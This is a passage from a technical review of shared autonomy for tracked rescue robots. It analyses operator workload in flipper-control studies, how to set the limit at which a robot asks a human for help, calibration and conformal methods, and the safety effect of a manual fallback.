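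A monitor can record heart rate throughout a mission without anyone having to question the operator. However, Číhala and colleagues argue that heart rate changes too slowly to show the load from a single obstacle. It also rises with heat, physical effort and fear, and tends to fall as people get used to an experiment. They cite Fernandez Rojas and colleagues for the heart-rate method, but that work is, according to its title, a study of brain signals. Brain signals change much faster than heart rate, but recording them requires electrodes on the scalp, which are awkward in a rescue team's command post.

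Číhala and colleagues instead measure load by the operator's commands, which software can log without extra equipment or interruptions. The log gives a separate value for each obstacle. To justify the method, they cite *Comparative Analysis of 3D Robot Teleoperation Interfaces with Novice Users* (Labonté, Boissy and Michaud, 2010), in which 37 beginners drove a telepresence robot in home-like rooms. That robot had no flippers, so the link between commands and effort may differ on rubble.

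The controls also affect the count. In Labonté and colleagues' interface, the operator could hold down a virtual joystick for a whole journey, or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. Using the joystick involves far more command activity, even if the operator watches the robot just as closely in both cases.

Different measures of operator load can lead to different conclusions about the same task. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people steered a remote robot along a path with different amounts of automatic help. Their NASA-TLX scores were clearly lower when the robot had more autonomy. They also had to tap a rhythm while steering, because tapping usually becomes less regular when the main task takes more attention. Autonomy had no clear effect on their tapping errors or on their pupil size, which increases with mental effort.

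The tapping and pupil measurements may not have been sensitive enough. People may also have rated the task as easier partly because they knew the robot was helping, since they correctly noticed how much autonomy it had. A study with only one measure of load cannot rule out either problem.

### How much automation rescue teams used

Early developers of shared autonomy for tracked robots wanted to reduce the operator's workload. In *Shared Autonomy System for Turning Tracked Vehicles on Rough Terrain*, Okada, Nagatani and colleagues (2010) describe a system in which the operator drives the main tracks and a controller moves the flippers. Their first controller spread the flippers out to keep them on the ground, which made the robot harder for the operator to turn, so they added a second controller for turning.

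*Shared autonomy system for tracked vehicles on rough terrain* (Okada, Nagatani and colleagues, 2011) presents a fuller system in which the operator only has to give the direction of travel. Two or three laser scanners measure slices of the terrain near the robot. Software combines the slices into a three-dimensional model, which the controller uses to set the flippers. The group tested the system's reliability on real rough terrain.

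A reliable controller should reduce the operator's load, but it is not guaranteed to. Číhala and colleagues write that many developers assume it does, and give as examples the planner of Xu and colleagues and the Prague group's own 2014 controller.

The saving also depends on whether operators use the automation. Larochelle and colleagues observed firefighters during 40-minute reconnaissance missions at a training site. From a remote command post, the firefighters could use a ground robot with several levels of autonomy and a remote-controlled flying robot. They drove manually three times as much as with any level of autonomy, or about three quarters of the time if the comparison is with all the autonomous modes combined. The researchers conclude that reliability, trust and transparency must improve before users will delegate control, however capable the robots are.

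IEEE Spectrum's *Robot to Human* (2013) describes firefighter trials in Montelibretti, Italy, in which a ground robot entered a smoke-filled road tunnel with overturned motorcycles and spilled pallets. The robot could drive through the wreckage on its own while the team searched its video for victims, but the firefighters usually took manual control after a few metres. Microphones recorded signs of stress, such as a higher pitch in the driver's voice.

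Taking manual control is sensible if a wrong movement could tip the robot over. But a flipper controller saves operators effort only if they use it, and a safety check that stops the robot when the situation is unclear could discourage them from using it.

### Six flipper controls on thirteen obstacles

In a 2025 study, Číhala and colleagues measured both operator load and traversal quality for six methods of controlling a simulated four-track robot. The operator controlled the robot's speed and heading in all six methods, which differed only in who set the flippers and how.

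In the first method, the operator adjusted the four flipper angles freely. In the second, the operator chose among five presets. The third combined the same presets with the anti-stuck routine.

Two other methods used neural networks to set the flippers, based on a map of ground heights, the flipper angles, and the body's roll and pitch. The first network was a classifier that chose among the five presets, again with the anti-stuck routine. The second set the flipper positions directly, without that routine. The researchers trained both on recorded driving. The second network was their version of a controller that Pan and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, so its results may not represent the original.

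The sixth method, which they call semi-autonomous, was new. Part of it keeps the robot's belly clear of the ground by turning each flipper at the speed

θ̇ = p · (d_d − d)

where d is the smallest distance between the belly and the ground, d_d is that distance on flat ground, and p sets the strength of the response. When an obstacle comes close to the belly, the flippers push down to lift the body, and they move faster the smaller the gap is. The other part turns the front flippers to match the steepest surface just ahead, so that the robot meets an edge smoothly. It works from a deliberately coarse map that leaves out small bumps. The rear flippers always use the clearance rule, while the operator switches the front pair between the two behaviours.

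The thirteen obstacles were a staircase, ramps, and wooden pallets. Some pallets lay at an angle to the robot's path, others were tilted and partly buried, and one obstacle consisted of two stacks of double pallets. The simulation ran in real time, so the operator had to react as quickly as with a real robot.

One experienced operator collected the data, trying to do as well as possible on every obstacle. The results give a single value for each method on each obstacle, with no measure of how much repeated runs varied, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

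### How the study scores load

Číhala and colleagues describe their measure of load as the number of commands, but their formula adds up the time for which the operator uses each control:

CL = Σᵢ Σⱼ bⱼᵢ · Δtᵢ

Here bⱼᵢ is 1 if the operator is using button or stick j during time step i and 0 otherwise, and Δtᵢ is the length of that step. Suppose the operator pushes the driving stick for 10 seconds and turns a front flipper for 3 of those seconds. The flipper needs the other stick and a shoulder button at the same time, so the total is 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 seconds. With a preset, the operator might instead press one button for 0.2 seconds, which would make the total 10.2 seconds.

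The measure therefore favours presets partly because of how the game controller works. Choosing the right preset may take as much thought as turning a flipper, but the formula counts only the button press. It also leaves out the effort of watching the robot, so an operator who studies a picture for a minute without touching the controls has a load of zero.

To compare obstacles, the researchers convert CL to a score between 0 and 1 with N(x, x̂), the formula that the 2026 study uses for shock and tilt. For load, x is CL and x̂ is the lowest CL required on that obstacle, taken from manual runs. The formula suits shock because a harder jolt should get a lower score. The score for load also falls as load rises, from 1 at no load to 0.54 at x̂ and 0.24 at twice x̂.

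The published results reverse this scale. Číhala and colleagues treat lower values as better, assign 1 to a failed crossing as the highest load, and describe the obstacle with a score of 0.76 as the most demanding for manual control. Neither N nor 1 − N fits all the published values. The simplest explanation for the reversal is that they calculated 1 − N, but the lowest possible manual score would then be 0.46, and manual control scored 0.42 and 0.37 on two obstacles. The scores can still be used to rank load, with lower meaning less, but they can't safely be converted back into seconds.

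Traversal quality is the mean of a score for shock and a score for ground clearance. Tilt was added only in the 2026 study. The software divides each obstacle into ten stretches and uses the worst moment in each, so one early mistake does not ruin the score for the whole obstacle. A failed crossing gets a quality of 0 and a load of 1.

### Load and quality for each method

The table gives the means over all thirteen obstacles.

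| Flipper control | Load (lower is better) | Quality (higher is better) | Failed obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, free angles | 0.553 | 0.774 | 0 |
| Manual, presets | 0.644 | 0.373 | 6 |
| Manual, presets with anti-stuck | 0.356 | 0.723 | 0 |
| Semi-autonomous | 0.400 | 0.738 | 0 |
| Classifier choosing presets, with anti-stuck | 0.357 | 0.704 | 0 |
| Continuous neural controller | 0.683 | 0.322 | 7 |

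Some of these values differ from the paper's text, which lists only five failures for plain presets and gives the classifier a quality of 0.72. The text also puts the operator load with the classifier at nearly half that of free manual control, but in the table it is about 65%.

Free manual control had the best traversal quality, and its lead came entirely from ground clearance. It scored 0.86 for clearance, while the next best method scored 0.74. It scored 0.68 for shock, the lowest of the four methods that crossed every obstacle. The classifier gave the smoothest ride, with a shock score of 0.75, but the robot's belly often came close to the ground.

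The semi-autonomous method reached 95% of the quality of free manual control with 28% less operator load. This is a good compromise for an operator who drives all the time, but it would be less useful after a handover, because both of its behaviours depend on the same kind of height map that has just proved insufficient for the safety check.

With the anti-stuck routine, choosing presets by hand produced the same load score as letting the classifier choose them, and slightly better traversal quality. The classifier probably still saved the operator some effort, because the operator no longer had to decide which preset to use, but the load score is based on button presses and can hardly detect this.

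Adding presets would not necessarily help, since Číhala and colleagues found that even an experienced operator could not handle more than five. If a handover offers the operator settings beyond the presets that just failed, a predicted picture of the robot's posture may be easier to work with than more buttons.

Inexperienced operators who used free manual control had high load and low traversal quality. A firefighter who uses the robot a few times a year may therefore not have the low load of a well-practised expert. They might find a flipper request harder and solve it less well.

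### Does unreliable automation raise the load?

Číhala and colleagues conclude that poor automatic controllers increase the operator's load. They argue that when the flippers do the wrong thing, the operator has to compensate by steering and adjusting speed, which can take more effort than the automation saves. The results for the continuous neural controller seem to confirm this, with a load of 0.683 against 0.553 for free manual control.

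But that number consists mostly of penalties. The controller failed seven of the thirteen obstacles, and each failure counts as a load of 1 whatever the operator did. It crossed obstacles 1, 2, 6, 9, 10 and 11, with these loads:

0.43 + 0.41 + 0.27 + 0.28 + 0.23 + 0.26 = 1.88

1.88 / 6 = 0.313

Adding the seven penalties gives the published mean:

(1.88 + 7) / 13 = 0.683

On the same six obstacles, free manual control had these loads:

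0.57 + 0.59 + 0.53 + 0.42 + 0.69 + 0.37 = 3.17

3.17 / 6 = 0.528

On the six obstacles where the continuous controller worked, operator load was about 40% lower than with manual control, and it was lower on each one. The next table compares all five methods that crossed these obstacles.

| Flipper control | Mean load on the six | Mean quality on the six |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, free angles | 0.528 | 0.793 |
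| Manual, presets with anti-stuck | 0.340 | 0.720 |
| Semi-autonomous | 0.372 | 0.765 |
| Classifier choosing presets, with anti-stuck | 0.342 | 0.737 |
| Continuous neural controller | 0.313 | 0.698 |

The method with the highest load in the published ranking has the lowest load here. Its load is only slightly lower than that of the two preset methods, and the difference is too small to mean much with one operator. Still, nothing in these six crossings suggests that the operator had to work hard to compensate for the method.

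This comparison favors the continuous controller because it includes only obstacles the controller could cross. The operator may have struggled hard on the other seven before giving up, but the published data replace the operator's load on those attempts with the penalty. For the overall mean load to match that of free manual control, the seven failed attempts would have needed a mean load of about 0.76, as high as the most demanding manual crossing in the study. That is possible, but only the unpublished command logs from the failed runs could show it.

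They have driven these robots in the field for years, and they also mention that operators there spent a lot of effort correcting automatic flippers. That experience deserves some weight, but they give no measurements from it.

The claim that unreliable automation raises operator load is plausible, but the 2025 figures do not demonstrate it. They do show that a controller can be easy to drive with on some obstacles and useless on others, which is the situation a handover is meant for.

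### What a handover would do to the average

The same figures allow a rough estimate of a handover's effect. Suppose the continuous controller handles the six obstacles it can cross, and the operator takes over with free manual control on the other seven. The seven manual crossings have a total load of 4.01 and a total quality of 5.31, while the controller's six have a total quality of 4.19. The means are then

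load: (1.88 + 4.01) / 13 = 0.453

quality: (4.19 + 5.31) / 13 = 0.731

This combination has 18% less load than manual control throughout, and about 6% lower quality. It would make a controller usable even though it fails more than half the course on its own. But the semi-autonomous method has both lower load (0.400) and higher quality (0.738) without any handover. If the operator has to be called this often, a better controller is preferable.

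The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the controller recognises every obstacle it cannot cross before reaching it, and that the operator starts each of the seven from the beginning. In a real handover, the operator would take over partway up and would also have to spend effort working out how the robot is standing.

### Sudden requests and peaks in load

The operator's load also varies widely between obstacles. The mean is 0.453, but the load would be 0.23 on obstacle 10, where the controller does well, and 0.76 on obstacle 8, where the operator has to coordinate all the flippers.

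An invented mission shows the same thing over time. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, driving with manual flippers costs an operator 50 throughout a 20-minute mission. With automatic flippers, the load is 30, except during two requests of 90 seconds each, when it rises to 90. The average is

(17 × 30 + 3 × 90) / 20 = 39

This is well below 50, although for three minutes the operator has little attention for anything else. Five such requests would raise the average to 52.5 and cancel the saving. A controller that rarely requests help can therefore reduce the operator's effort overall but still overload them at times.

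The robot may hand over control while the operator is busy with other work. *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team used a tracked robot and drones to inspect damaged historic buildings in Mirandola, Italy, after the 2012 earthquakes. The ground robot's operator and the drone operator both suffered from cognitive overload. Ground missions lasted about half an hour and alternated between driving and observing, which gave the ground operator moments to relax, whereas the drone operator had to pay attention all the time.

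In Mirandola, the operator got a break from driving when the robot stood still. A flipper request could take that break away, because the operator then has to think hardest while the robot is stopped. An operator who was using the stop to study a crack in a wall also has to drop that task and find their place again later.

Research on cars suggests another drawback. Eriksson notes in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* that drivers react more slowly after exposure to automation. A few extra seconds matter less when the robot is standing safely, but an operator who has paid little attention to the flippers for ten minutes has more to catch up on when the request comes, which would make the peak in workload higher or longer. Studies of flipper control have not measured this effect.

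The command-based measure would be especially misleading for handovers. The operator may look at the camera image and the map for 40 seconds and then press one button, so the formula would record almost nothing for the hardest part of the task. A controller that handed over control more often might even appear to reduce load, because the robot stands still and the driving stick is at rest while the operator decides.

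A NASA-TLX score for the whole mission would dilute the load from a request that lasted 90 seconds. Researchers could instead ask the operator to rate load from 1 to 5 after each request and at random moments between requests. They could also measure how much attention the operator has left during a request with a second task, such as responding to a light. Voice pitch is another option, because rescue teams already talk by radio. Researchers should report each measure's maximum for each request as well as its mean for the mission.

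The team can also share the load. The project behind the Mirandola deployment developed software that estimates each person's task load and emotional state, and can suggest a different level of autonomy or notify a colleague to help. Such a system might send a request for flipper control to a second trained operator while the first continues the search. The second operator would first need to learn how the robot got there, so this works best if they have been following its camera image. That is also work, but it isn't included in a count of commands.

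## Setting the limit at which the robot asks for help

Pecka and colleagues use a safety limit ε of 0.8 only as an example. A sensible limit depends on how often the operator would fail in the same situation, how serious an accident would be, and how disruptive a handover is.

### Weighing an accident against a handover

Let C be the cost of an accident and h the cost of a handover, in the same unit. If the robot uses its best preset, it has an accident with probability 1 − S, so driving on costs (1 − S)C on average. If the operator sets the flippers, they fail with probability p, and the handover costs h whatever happens. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

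(1 − S)C > pC + h

Dividing by C and rearranging gives S < 1 − p − h/C, so the limit should be

ε = 1 − p − h/C

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an accident takes up an hour of the mission and a handover takes up three minutes, so h/C = 0.05. For an expert who fails 15% of the time, ε = 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8. For a novice who fails 45% of the time, ε = 0.5.

The L-shape in the earlier table of presets had an S of 0.52, between these two limits. Driving on would cause an average delay of 28.8 minutes. Asking for help would cause a delay of 12 minutes with the expert and 30 with the novice, so the robot should call the expert but not the novice.

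The limit rises with the seriousness of the possible accident, but never above 1 − p. For the expert, the maximum is 0.85, even if the robot is standing above a trapped person and an accident would be far worse than a handover. A cautious designer who set ε to 0.95 would cause extra accidents, because the robot would hand over control when S is between 0.85 and 0.95, where the controller is less likely to fail than the operator.

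In this rule, p is the operator's failure rate when the robot asks for help, which nobody has measured. It probably varies with the ground. On wet boulders, S might fall to 0.5 and p might rise to 0.5, and asking would then take three minutes without making the crossing any safer. Where the map has a gap that the operator can see into with the camera, p may be much lower.

### Retreating, or measuring first

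The robot can also back away and try another route. Let b be the probability of an accident during the retreat and r the cost of the lost time or the abandoned goal. As shares of C, the three options cost

drive on: 1 − S

ask: p + h/C

retreat: b + r/C

The best option has the smallest value. The table uses S = 0.52 and b = 0.02. The detour adds six minutes (r/C = 0.10), including the time to alert the operator, who steers. Giving up the only route to a casualty is equivalent to a 36-minute delay (r/C = 0.60).

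| Situation | Drive on | Ask | Retreat | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, detour available | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | Retreat |
| Novice, detour available | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Retreat |
| Expert, only route | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.62 | Ask |
| Novice, only route | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Drive on |

With a detour this cheap, the robot should drive on only if S exceeds 0.88.

*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) measured how much a planner gains from information about the alternatives. In its simulations, damaged walking robots could take a direct route, a mixed route or a long detour, or decline the mission. One planner received scores for which choice was best and could only accept the preferred route or decline. Two others received predicted outcomes, so they could switch to a safer route. When the limit on choosing an infeasible route was 5% of missions, the first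 planner declined 31.8% of missions with a four-legged robot, and the other two declined 7–8%. With a humanoid robot, the figures were 56.6% and 35–36%. A flipper controller would similarly need an estimate for the retreat as well as an S for each preset.

The same arithmetic shows when the robot should touch the ground with its arm before calling anyone. In the earlier example with one hidden tile, the best preset had an S of 0.69, and knowing the tile's height would raise that to 0.93 on average. Calling the expert immediately takes 12 minutes. Touching the tile takes 45 seconds and reduces the average time lost to accidents to 0.07 × 60 = 4.2 minutes, for a total of about five minutes. Touching first is better, even if it takes nine touches to get the same result.

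### Chow's rule and learning to defer

A similar rule was developed earlier for programs that classify things, such as handwritten letters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that such a program should refuse to answer if the expected cost of answering is higher than a fixed cost of refusing. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs 0.2, the program should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. Setting the cost of refusing to p + h/C turns Chow's rule into the formula for ε.

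A rescue team may not be able to measure the harm of wrecking a robot and the harm of interrupting an operator on the same scale. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes two alternatives that don't require a common scale. The team can set the highest acceptable failure rate among the decisions the program makes itself, then have it ask for help as rarely as possible within that limit. Or it can set how often the program must decide for itself, then minimise the failure rate among those decisions. Franc and colleagues prove that both alternatives lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a single limit on the risk of each decision.

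Suppose a drive includes 100 flipper decisions, of which 60 have an S of 0.98, 25 have 0.90 and 15 have 0.60. If S is accurate, using the best preset every time would cause an average of 9.7 failures. With a limit of 0.8, the robot would make 85 decisions itself and fail in an average of 3.7 of them, or 4.4%, which meets a target of 5%. But this target applies to the average, and 25 of the accepted decisions each have a 10% risk of failure.

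Chow sets a fixed penalty for passing on a case, which assumes that whoever decides next is equally reliable in every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops this assumption and calls the resulting problem "learning to defer". Its example is a program that is bad at detecting a rare type of skin cancer and passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

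Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if only mistakes count, a program should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. They also allow a cost of consulting the expert that varies from case to case. For a flipper controller, this means replacing the fixed limit with one that depends on the state x:

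ε(x) = 1 − p(x) − h(x)/C

Mozannar and Sontag also show that training the program first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can be a mistake. A simple program cannot do well on every kind of case, so it should specialise in those the expert handles badly. A controller with only five presets is simple in this sense, so its developers could concentrate the training on obstacles where operators often fail and accept more requests for help on the others.

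To learn p(x), developers would need records of how well operators did in many different states. In classification, they can check both the expert's answer and the program's against the correct one. They can't do this with a real robot, because once the operator has changed the flippers, nobody can find out whether the rejected preset would have worked. A simulator can replay the same state with the operator's change and with the preset.

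The operator's camera image matters here because an expert with knowledge the program lacks can outperform even the best possible classifier, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes.

### Testing whether S is calibrated

The rule works only if S is calibrated, meaning configurations with an S of about 0.8 are safe about 80% of the time. To test this, developers can run the controller's top-rated preset in many states, including some below the limit, preferably in a simulator. They then group the trials by predicted S and compare each group's mean prediction with the share that ended safely. The table shows invented results for 200 trials.

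| Mean predicted S | Trials | Safe outcomes | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 72 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, describe a common summary, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of trials:

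(80 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.065

This matters more than its size suggests because the largest gap is just above the limit, where it does the most harm. Configurations in the second group pass a limit of 0.8 although they are safe only 75% of the time. In the example with the expert, driving on in these configurations has an expected harm of 0.25 accidents, while asking for help is counted as 0.20.

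Sixty trials are too few to be sure of this, because a 95% confidence interval for that group runs from about 0.63 to 0.84. Developers would need about 250 trials close to the limit to estimate the true share to within five percentage points.

To be useful, S must distinguish safe states from unsafe ones as well as be well calibrated. If 80% of all states are safe, a program that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but gives safe and unsafe states the same value. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The constant program scores 0.16, and one that correctly predicts 1 or 0 every time scores 0.

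The test should cover the preset the controller would choose. That preset has the highest of five noisy estimates of S, so its estimate is often too high, even if the estimates are accurate on average.

If the test reveals errors, developers can correct S with a curve fitted to the trials, or use different limits. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate limit for each class. On a flipper robot, each preset could have its own limit. If the V-shape's S is typically 0.1 too high, its limit should be 0.9 instead of 0.8.

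A different reward could also make S easier to calibrate. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show that, for tasks that either succeed or fail, the prediction with the best Brier score is the controller's value function, which is its expected long-run reward. A flipper controller that received 1 for a safe crossing and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, could learn the probability of success directly. Pitch and roughness penalties would then no longer push the value of a safe climb below zero.

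### Limits with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction sets a limit from past cases without requiring S to be calibrated. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the argument behind it. Take N past scores and one new one, and assume that they are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so if there are no ties,

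P(new score ≤ k-th smallest past score) = k / (N + 1)

Suppose developers have collected 99 configurations that turned out unsafe, each from a different obstacle, and sorted them by S. They set ε to the 95th smallest value. The next unsafe configuration then has a 95/100 chance of scoring no higher than ε, so it has only a 5% chance of passing. They need at least 19 unsafe configurations to get a 5% error rate. If S separates safe from unsafe configurations poorly, the error rate still holds, but the limit is so high that the robot stops constantly.

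The 5% is the share of unsafe configurations that pass, not the share of passing configurations that are unsafe. Suppose 200 of 1,000 configurations are unsafe. On average, 10 of those would pass. If only 90 of the 800 safe ones also pass, 10% of the passing configurations are unsafe.

Iqbal and Kumar use conformal risk control, a related method that limits an average loss. Their loss Lᵢ is the share of robot i's missions in which the planner picks an infeasible route. They choose the smallest safety margin λ for which

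(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 100 calibration robots and a target of 5%, the losses may add up to at most 4.05.

The method requires a loss that never increases as the margin grows. A flipper controller's loss can increase, because a higher limit may rule out a safe preset and leave only a dangerous one whose S is overestimated. Iqbal and Kumar solve the same problem for routes by using, for each margin, the worst loss at that margin or any larger one.

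The target applies on average over many calibrations, so a single calibration can exceed it. In one of the 20 ways Iqbal and Kumar divided their robots, the loss was 5.8% at the 5% target. The total also includes declined missions, so a planner that declined every mission would meet any target.

Exchangeability is the main obstacle in rescue work. Data from a hundred laboratory pallets are a poor guide to a collapsed ceiling, and a hundred readings from one staircase are not a hundred independent cases. When Iqbal and Kumar tested four-legged robots with worse damage than any in the calibration set, the planners still chose infeasible routes in fewer than 5% of missions, but declined 45–61% of them. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover damage outside the calibration range.

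### Robots that decide when to ask

Recent field studies have tested help requests from robots that were stuck or short of information, but none involved flippers. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated drives to train a program to decide when an exploring robot should alert its operator. The program also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. These predictions correspond roughly to S and 1 − p in the cost rule.

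Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors in three 10-minute sessions while checking images of detected objects. They could place waypoints to guide the robot. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it sent alerts based on fixed thresholds, such as moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. The table gives the mean results.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
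|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Fewer, better-timed requests led to more exploration and less work. The robot still asked for help about once a minute, and more than a third of the learned alerts did not lead to an intervention that made measurable progress.

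In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, under which the robot asked for help whenever predicted progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2. With this rule, the robot explored 219 m² with simulated experts and 205 m² with simulated novices, compared with 232 and 217 m² for the full program. Unlike the formula for ε, the full program also takes later consequences into account.

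*When to Ask for Help* (Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road vehicle that asks a drone for help instead of a person. Its planner scores 128 possible movements by how likely they are to avoid obstacles. If the score stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the software recalculates it twice, once treating the uncertain map cells as free and once as occupied. It requests an aerial obstacle map only if either recalculation improves the score enough.

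In 180 simulated drives, the vehicle reached its goal 178 times with this method and 167 times without help. The drone flew for 31.5 seconds per drive on average, compared with 256 seconds when it mapped continuously. In the field, the vehicle made eight requests. Network faults blocked two of them, and the six maps that arrived all allowed the vehicle to continue.

The test is optimistic because it uses the better of the two possible answers, regardless of how likely that answer is. A flipper controller could weight the answers by their probabilities, as in the example with the hidden tile. It could then skip using the arm when no likely height would make a preset safe.

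These request rates depend on the chosen thresholds as well as the robots, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends publishing the rates with the calibration data and detector details.

### Several robots sharing one operator

When one operator serves several robots, h also includes the time a robot spends waiting for its turn. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's average workload as

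ρ = N · T_int / T_auto

where N is the number of robots, T_int the time the operator spends helping one robot and T_auto that robot's total running time. From measurements on single robots doing four manipulation tasks, it estimates that ten robots would keep an operator busy for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. It also warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long robots wait.

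A standard queueing model gives rough estimates of the waiting times. In this example, the average time is 30 minutes for a robot's driving between requests and three minutes for the operator's handling of each request. Requests arrive independently, and the operator answers them one at a time. The last column applies the cost rule with p = 0.15 and C = 60 minutes.

| Robots | Operator busy | Mean wait | h | ε |
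|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0 min | 3.0 min | 0.80 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3 min | 3.3 min | 0.80 |
| 5 | 44% | 1.4 min | 4.4 min | 0.78 |
| 8 | 66% | 3.3 min | 6.3 min | 0.75 |
| 10 | 79% | 5.2 min | 8.2 min | 0.71 |

A lower limit would in turn reduce the number of requests and shorten the queue, so a designer would have to repeat the calculation until the results stop changing. Each request also delays the robots waiting behind it, and the table does not include that delay.

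A lower limit means accepting more accidents to save time, so the team should set the limit before the mission. If an accident could injure someone, C is so large that waiting a few minutes in a queue hardly changes ε. A long queue is also a reason to retreat or add an operator.

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found an average wait of under 10 minutes with one remote driver for every two trucks. That wait may be acceptable for freight, but in the rescue example, a 10-minute wait would raise h to 13 minutes and lower ε to 0.63.

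Operators may be able to handle some requests at the same time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that remote operators of automated vehicles could manage several vehicles at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. However, these operators were alert and rested.

Requests for help do not always arrive independently. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, and some asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Rescue robots that enter the same cloud of dust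 could overload their operator in the same way.

The operator then has to decide which robot to help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a scheduling result that, if every answer takes equally long, the best order starts with the robot for which each minute of delay does the most harm and ends with the one for which it does the least. A robot that may slide off a slope should therefore come before one on a level floor, even if it asked later.

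That result covers only the requests already in the queue, but a robot that is still driving may get stuck next. Researchers model this as a restless bandit, a problem in which every robot's state keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it. Whittle's index is a practical way to choose which robot to help. For each robot separately, the software calculates the penalty on operator time at which helping and not helping would be equally good, then sends the operator to the robot with the highest value. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) reports that this method came close to the best possible result in a simulation with semi-autonomous robots.

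Both methods need someone to supply the costs. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) instead learns priorities from the operator's choices while there are only a few robots to watch. With a larger fleet, the software picks the robot the operator would probably choose if they could watch every robot. It would also copy the operator's mistakes, such as overlooking a robot whose tilt does not show in its camera image.

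## Effect of the manual fallback on overall safety

A manual fallback can prevent accidents only where the robot hands over control, so it does not help at obstacles that the controller wrongly classifies as safe. Its effect on overall safety therefore depends on what share of accidents would happen at obstacles where the robot hands over control, and on how well the operator handles those obstacles.

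### Counting prevented and remaining accidents

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A robot meets 100 obstacles, and at 10 of them no preset passes the safety limit. If it drove on with its best preset, it would have an accident at 4 of those 10 on average. An operator who takes over has an accident at 1.5 of them. At the other 90 obstacles some preset passes, but 0.9 crossings still end badly, for example because the map left out a log. The totals are

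without the fallback: 4 + 0.9 = 4.9

with the fallback: 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4

The fallback prevents about half of the accidents. The table shows how the result changes with the operator's skill.

| Operator's failure rate after a request | Accidents after requests | Undetected accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
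| 50% | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Even a perfect operator would not prevent the 0.9 undetected accidents. Handing over control improves safety only if the operator fails at fewer than 40% of the ten obstacles where the operator takes over, because the controller would have failed at 40% of them. The operator's failure rate should be compared with this figure, not with the controller's 4.9% failure rate over the whole course. If the controller is too cautious and would have failed at only one of the ten, an operator who fails at an average of 1.5 makes the system less safe.

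The fallback also causes some new accidents, which the total does not show separately. Of the ten requests, six concern obstacles that the controller would have crossed safely. If the operator fails 15% of the time on every kind of obstacle, they prevent 3.4 of the controller's 4 accidents on average but have 0.9 accidents at the other six obstacles. Accident reports would list those 0.9 as the operator's fault but would not include the 3.4 that the operator prevented.

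Much of the protection comes from stopping. A robot that stopped at all ten obstacles and stayed there would have only the 0.9 undetected accidents, provided it could stand safely. Having the operator drive it across the obstacles adds 1.5 accidents. Retreating may therefore be safer than asking the operator to take over when there is another route.

Halting has its own risk. If the robot slides or tips in 5% of the halts before the operator can act, the total rises from 2.4 to about 2.8.

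Asking the operator to take over more often can increase the total number of accidents, even if it prevents some that the robot would not have detected. Suppose a stricter limit doubles the requests from 10 to 20 and prevents 0.5 of the 0.9 expected undetected accidents. If the operator also fails at 15% of the ten additional obstacles, that adds 1.5 accidents, and the expected total rises from 2.4 to 3.4. The stricter limit improves safety only if the operator fails at fewer than 5% of the additional obstacles.

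### How ground robots fail in the field

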